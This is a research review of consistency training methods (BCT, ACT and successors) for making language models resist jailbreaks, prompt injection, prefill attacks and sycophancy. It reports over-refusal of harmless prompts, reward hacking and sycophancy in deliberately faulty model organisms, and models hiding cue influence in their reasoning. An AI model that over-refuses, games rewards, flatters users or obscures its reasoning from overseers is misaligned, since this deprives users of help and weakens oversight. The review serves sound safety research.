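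Some of the over-refusal came from which run the researchers chose to report. They write that other BCT runs on Gemini were somewhat less safe but refused fewer harmless prompts, so a developer who cared more about helpfulness could have picked one of those. But in their discussion they mention only a "small impact on instruction-following abilities", which is hard to reconcile with a 25-point drop on WildJailbreak.

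Their main reply is that developers normally mix in harmless prompts with helpful answers, and that this should fix over-refusal. They did not test this, because they left such data out to compare the methods in isolation. Later work on other models suggests that they are partly right. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used a method inspired by BCT to train Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own safe responses to jailbreaks that sometimes worked on it. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. When they mixed in an equal number of such harmless prompts with helpful answers, the refusal rate fell to 30–51%, while the ASR on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts rose from 2–3% to 5–8%, still below the original 11.5%.

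The choice of harmless examples also makes a large difference. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that safety training teaches a model to associate refusal with the innocent parts of a harmful request, such as "Can you help me". When they trained a version of Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests and mixed in about 22,000 general instructions, it refused nearly all the harmless prompts in a hard over-refusal test. When they instead mixed in 248 harmless examples, made by removing the harmful intent from the training requests, it refused 59%. It had refused 17% before the training. Mixing in the right data would therefore probably reduce Gemini's over-refusal, but it might not eliminate it and could make some jailbreaks work again.

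### ACT compared with BCT

Irpan and colleagues expected either that a model could not learn to match its activations at all, or that ACT would be much more effective than BCT because it acts directly on the model's internal computation. Training worked, but ACT was at best slightly better than BCT, and it was much worse on jailbreaks. The researchers recommend BCT, which is also simpler to run because it needs no access to activations.

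Training with either ACT or BCT does little to lower the other's loss, so ACT isn't just a weaker form of BCT. Gautam and colleagues reproduced this pattern on Gemma 3 4B. Irpan and colleagues guess that ACT teaches a model to be cautious about judging a request harmful, so that it misses many jailbreaks but seldom mistakes a harmless prompt for a harmful one.

If the two methods work differently, using both might combine their strengths, so the researchers trained Gemini with the ACT and BCT losses together. The resulting model had an average ASR of 6.6% and answered 75.7% of the harmless prompts, almost the same as with BCT alone. The BCT loss may have outweighed the much smaller ACT loss, so weighting the two losses differently could still work. Gautam and colleagues combined other pairs of consistency methods, either alternating between them or applying one after the other, and rarely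 got better results than with the stronger method alone.

The researchers also tested whether ACT needs to change the whole network. On Gemma 2 2B, they updated only the second half of the layers, and the combined sycophancy score fell from 0.612 to 0.600. They take this as a sign that sycophancy does not arise only in the later layers. But the difference is small, and accuracy was 1.4 points higher when they did not update the early layers.

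### Limits of the measurements

The jailbreak tests used fixed sets of prompts. Nobody studied the trained models to design new attacks against them, so the 2.9% failure rate on those prompts doesn't measure how often the models would fail against an attacker who adapts.

The confidence intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Irpan and colleagues report the best run of each method, and a second run with the same settings might have scored differently. Chua and colleagues averaged eight training runs per model to reduce this noise. Differences of a point or two between ACT and BCT therefore mean little, but the gap between them on Gemini's jailbreaks is far too large for this noise to matter.

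The over-refusal tests also recorded only whether a model answered, not how good the answer was. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore irrelevant remarks might also start to ignore relevant ones. Such a model could answer every harmless prompt and still miss a detail the user had asked it to consider. Their sycophancy test would not have caught this either, because it included only wrong suggestions.

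## When does consistency training fail, and what have later tests found?

BCT and ACT both train a model to copy its own behaviour on the clean prompt, so they help only if that behaviour is good. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, so they filtered their jailbreak examples.

### Models that already misbehave

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what can happen when the starting model is already at fault. Both work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. They built 108 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. These came from seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and each had one of four faults:

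- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored
- emergent misalignment, where narrow training on something like risky financial advice leads to much broader misbehaviour
- reliance on a spurious correlation, an accidental pattern in the training data
- sycophancy

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five of them, the model produces its own training labels, for example by revising a draft or choosing the response it is most confident in. They ran the other two, ACT and BCT, 20 times each for every fault. The table shows the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, and how many of the 20 runs reduced it.

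| Fault | ACT | Runs improved | BCT | Runs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 20 | −48.5 | 19 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 19 | −17.5 | 19 |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | 6 | −13.2 | 14 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 2 | +10.0 | 7 |

Sycophancy rose with both BCT and ACT, but only the rise with ACT was statistically significant. This looks like the opposite of the DeepMind result. Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose responses to clean prompts are usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their responses to clean prompts often were too.

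That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't obviously fit their example. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the wrapped prompt adds the user's wrong answer, 14. The clean prompt therefore contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The fault may have carried over in some other form, since Africa and Mani found that their models' sycophantic responses followed a rigid template of validation and praise.

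Instruction tuning, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, seems to protect against the problem. In a comparison using Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base models and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned ones. Africa and Mani ran only the five label-generating methods on the 70-billion-parameter models in this comparison, so the protection may not extend to ACT and BCT. They also warn that some developers may apply consistency training before instruction tuning.

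Africa and Mani think consistency training suppresses brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. Reward hacking takes many forms that vary with the task, whereas sycophancy is a single strategy, agreeing with the user, that works almost everywhere. They support this with their finding that two models' responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Simply training models on their own responses reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, which may explain some of the improvement, but ACT and BCT reduced it far more.

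Consistency training also had a side effect. The models' average score on a test of harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after the training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to repeat their safety tests after this kind of training.

Behaviour that is good on the training prompts can also be wrong elsewhere. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to stop Gemma 3 27B from sounding distressed when a user kept rejecting its answers. The model's average frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 out of 10, but the success rate of jailbreak attacks against it rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is a mistake when it should refuse.

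### Cues that are sometimes right

Irpan and colleagues tested sycophancy only with wrong suggestions, but users are sometimes right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested both right and wrong suggestions. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 questions with ACT, BCT and two newer methods. They then took questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one.

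Before training, the models followed both correct and incorrect suggestions more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both much less often, but they hadn't learned to judge which suggestions were correct. The two rates fell by similar amounts. Depending on the method, the drop for correct suggestions was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for incorrect ones.

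Training was likely to make models follow correct cues less often, because a model can minimise any of these training losses by ignoring the cue completely. Gupta and colleagues tried to prevent this by making BCT's target responses depend on whether the cue was correct. This made the models follow more correct suggestions, but also more wrong ones. A different objective may work better. Gupta and colleagues cite a study that used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with cues that were correct half the time. Its models still performed well when the cue was correct.

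The position of the cue also mattered, because every training cue came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions, and BCT left Llama slightly more likely to follow them than before training. Training BCT with cues in several positions, as Chua and colleagues had done, made it work for cues at the end too, but halved its benefit on Llama for cues at the front.

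A test inside the network suggests that the fix is only partial because consistency training weakens the pathway carrying the cue to the answer but leaves it in use. That pathway runs through a few attention heads. When Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to their values on the clean prompt, they corrected 60 to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, a share similar to that in models without consistency training. These results come from two small models that answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

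### Cues that the model stops mentioning

Chua and colleagues designed BCT partly to make a model's written reasoning a better guide to why it chose its answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that BCT can have the opposite effect in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on prompts that included an argument for a wrong answer. When a cue still changed the answer after BCT, the model was less likely to mention the cue in its response.

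This happens because the model writes the training targets without seeing the cue, so the targets never mention it, and SFT then discourages any response that does. Imran and colleagues call this obfuscation. It would make it harder to tell from a model's reasoning whether something improper influenced the model.

Part of the measured obfuscation could be an artefact. The researchers counted a cue as influential if the model's answer switched to the suggested one when they added it, but answers also switch by chance. If BCT removes much of the real influence, a larger share of the remaining switches happen by chance, and in those cases the model has no influence to report. However, mentions of new kinds of cue also fell on GPT-OSS-20B, where BCT did not reduce those cues' average influence. A control model trained only on clean prompts mentioned cues at close to the original rate. The obfuscation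 therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain.

### Which parts of the network to match

ACT matches the residual stream, but Gautam and colleagues tried matching two other parts of a transformer. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches how much each token attends to the others. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches activations inside the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

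AttCT and MLPCT both reduced sycophancy more than BCT did. On one set of new questions, AttCT left about 2% of the original excess in sycophantic answers, and MLPCT left 19%. ACT did best on MMLU, where it left 3%. On jailbreaks, the difference between AttCT and ACT was too small to tell which did better.

BCT did better when the fault developed over the course of a response. One such fault is persona drift, in which a model given a series of harmless biographical facts about a notorious person may start to answer as that person. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B not to adopt Hitler's persona when given such facts, then tested it on 44 personas, 43 of them new. BCT stopped the model from adopting any of them and preserved its normal behaviour with harmless figures. MLPCT also stopped the model from adopting the personas but made it behave worse with harmless figures, while ACT's results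 varied by persona. No method worked reliably when the facts came after the question, which is another sign that position matters.

In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's response so that the model continues as if it had already agreed. BCT eliminated the effect of these attacks, while the three activation methods had almost nothing useful to train on. The activation methods also worsened the model's frustration after repeated rejection.

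BCT could fix the main weakness of inoculation prompting, which is that the model can still misbehave when someone repeats the training instruction. Gautam and colleagues trained inoculated models to respond with that instruction present as they did without it. Misaligned answers fell to nearly zero on all three models tested.

They conclude that developers should match activations when a cue surrounds an otherwise unchanged request, and match outputs when the fault affects the whole response. But in their own test, training Gemma 3 27B with BCT on jailbreaks left it fulfilling 51% of harmful requests, compared with 49% before, whereas Irpan and colleagues had found that BCT made the same model safer. The two groups used different training data, which may explain the disagreement.

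### Reasoning models and adaptive attacks

At DeepMind, BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) mostly found the reverse in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, where they tested five models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Google's Gemma 4 E4B. On these models, BCT has to train on the whole reasoning text, whereas ACT matches only about six tokens just before the response begins.

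The main test used an adaptive attacker, a second language model that learned by trial and error to get past each defended model. The attacker succeeded nearly every time against models without consistency training. ACT cut its success with jailbreaks to nearly zero on three of the five models, while BCT was much less reliable. ACT and BCT were about equal on GPT-OSS-20B.

Shah and colleagues also tested prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. On GPT-OSS-20B, a fixed set of these attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after BCT and 29.6% after ACT. The adaptive attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time after BCT and 37.0% after ACT. Fixed tests can therefore make the weaker defence look stronger, and the DeepMind comparison used only fixed tests. Neither method protected Gemma 4 from adaptive prompt injection.

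The disagreement with DeepMind has several possible causes. Irpan and colleagues switched off Gemini's reasoning. Shah and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training, which Irpan and colleagues had deliberately left out, and used only about 100 jailbreak pairs per model. ACT also scored a few points below BCT on MMLU.

Their analysis of the trained models links ACT to Turner's earlier work on steering vectors. ACT could in principle learn a different correction for every prompt, but in these models its effect on jailbreaks was roughly one fixed shift in the activations. Adding that shift to the original model as a steering vector made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made it comply again. At low strengths, the vector had little effect on harmless prompts.

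### Training on the model's current responses

BCT trains the model to imitate good responses generated before training, but the model gets no feedback on how it would now answer the wrapped prompts. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model answer the wrapped prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores each token of that answer.

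Let $\tilde{x}$ be the wrapped prompt, $x$ the clean one and $y$ the answer. The score for token *t* is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_T$ is the probability under the frozen copy, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Suppose a user suggests answer A and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.8, while the frozen copy, which never saw the suggestion, gives it 0.1. Then $\delta_t = \log 8 \approx 2.1$, and training makes "A" less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is 0.

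Summed over an answer and averaged over the answers that the model might give, these scores equal a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the reverse KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x)\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\left[\sum_t \delta_t\right]$$

It is "reverse" because the average is over answers from the model in training. BCT instead uses answers from the original model.

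Three open-weight models picked the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. The on-policy method also did less damage to other abilities. When trained against sycophancy, GPT-OSS-20B lost 15 to 35 points on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions with BCT, but at most about 7 points with on-policy training. After BCT training against jailbreaks, it scored below 10% on all three tests.

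Irpan and colleagues saw no losses that severe with BCT, so the training setup may partly explain them. For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B for nine epochs on 100 harmful requests, whereas Irpan and colleagues trained for one epoch on a much larger set. In the sycophancy experiments, the on-policy method sampled four answers per prompt while BCT sampled one, so some of the on-policy method's advantage may have come from the extra data.

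Han and colleagues also used an adaptive attacker, and the on-policy models resisted it about 99% of the time. Their figures for BCT conflict. They write in the abstract that BCT resisted 87% of the attacks, but in the introduction that the attacker succeeded 87% of the time. In the results section, they report that the attacker succeeded 5% of the time on average, with rates of 12% and 4% on the two Qwen models and almost no difference between the methods on GPT-OSS-20B. The per-model figures fit the 5% average, which would make BCT only slightly weaker than the on-policy method.

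On-policy training takes much longer because the model has to keep generating new answers. For sycophancy, three on-policy runs took about 48 hours and cost $50, while six BCT runs took 2.5 hours and cost $9.

### Matching rates

Imran and colleagues also train on fresh answers, but they match only how often the model does some particular thing, such as choosing the suggested option. This is meant to avoid obfuscation, because the model can write whatever reasoning it likes. Suppose it chooses that option in a share $p$ of its answers to the wrapped prompt and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of its answers to the clean one. Each answer to the wrapped prompt then earns the reward

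$$r = -(p - p_{\mathrm{ref}})(T - p)$$

where *T* is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it does not. With $p = 0.4$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0.05$, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that ignores it earns −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. Once the rates match, both rewards are zero.

BCT reduced the influence of the cue used in training more than rate matching did. With new kinds of cue, rate matching did as well as BCT on Llama and better on GPT-OSS-20B. Rate matching also largely preserved the models' tendency to mention cues, although GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the training cue less often. Imran and colleagues caution that rewarding only the final answer does not guarantee honest reasoning, and cite work by Turner, Cloud and others showing that such rewards can still change what a model writes before the answer.

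Rate matching used only 64 training questions, against BCT's 2,048, but it needed 128 answers to each version of each question, or 16,384 in total. It can also appear to succeed when it hasn't. When Gupta and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B, the model began choosing option D on 54% of clean questions, which made it look resistant to any cue that pointed to another letter.

The method does not require a clean prompt, so it could be used where nobody can remove the cue. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly used reinforcement learning to make a model treat matched left-wing and right-wing topics alike.

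### Newer Gemini models and commercial use

No published study appears to have tested BCT or ACT on a Gemini model newer than 2.5 Flash. The later experiments used open-weight models, and the test on Gemma 4 comes closest to testing a current Google product. Many of these experiments come from two overlapping groups. David Demitri Africa is an author of three of the studies above, and Rico Angell is an author of two.

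Google does not appear to have said publicly that it trained any released model with BCT or ACT. Irpan and colleagues write only that BCT is probably easier than ACT to implement in production. Africa and Mani point out that the developers of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 have trained models on selected samples of the models' own responses. They count this as consistency training in a broad sense, but it does not pair clean prompts with wrapped ones.
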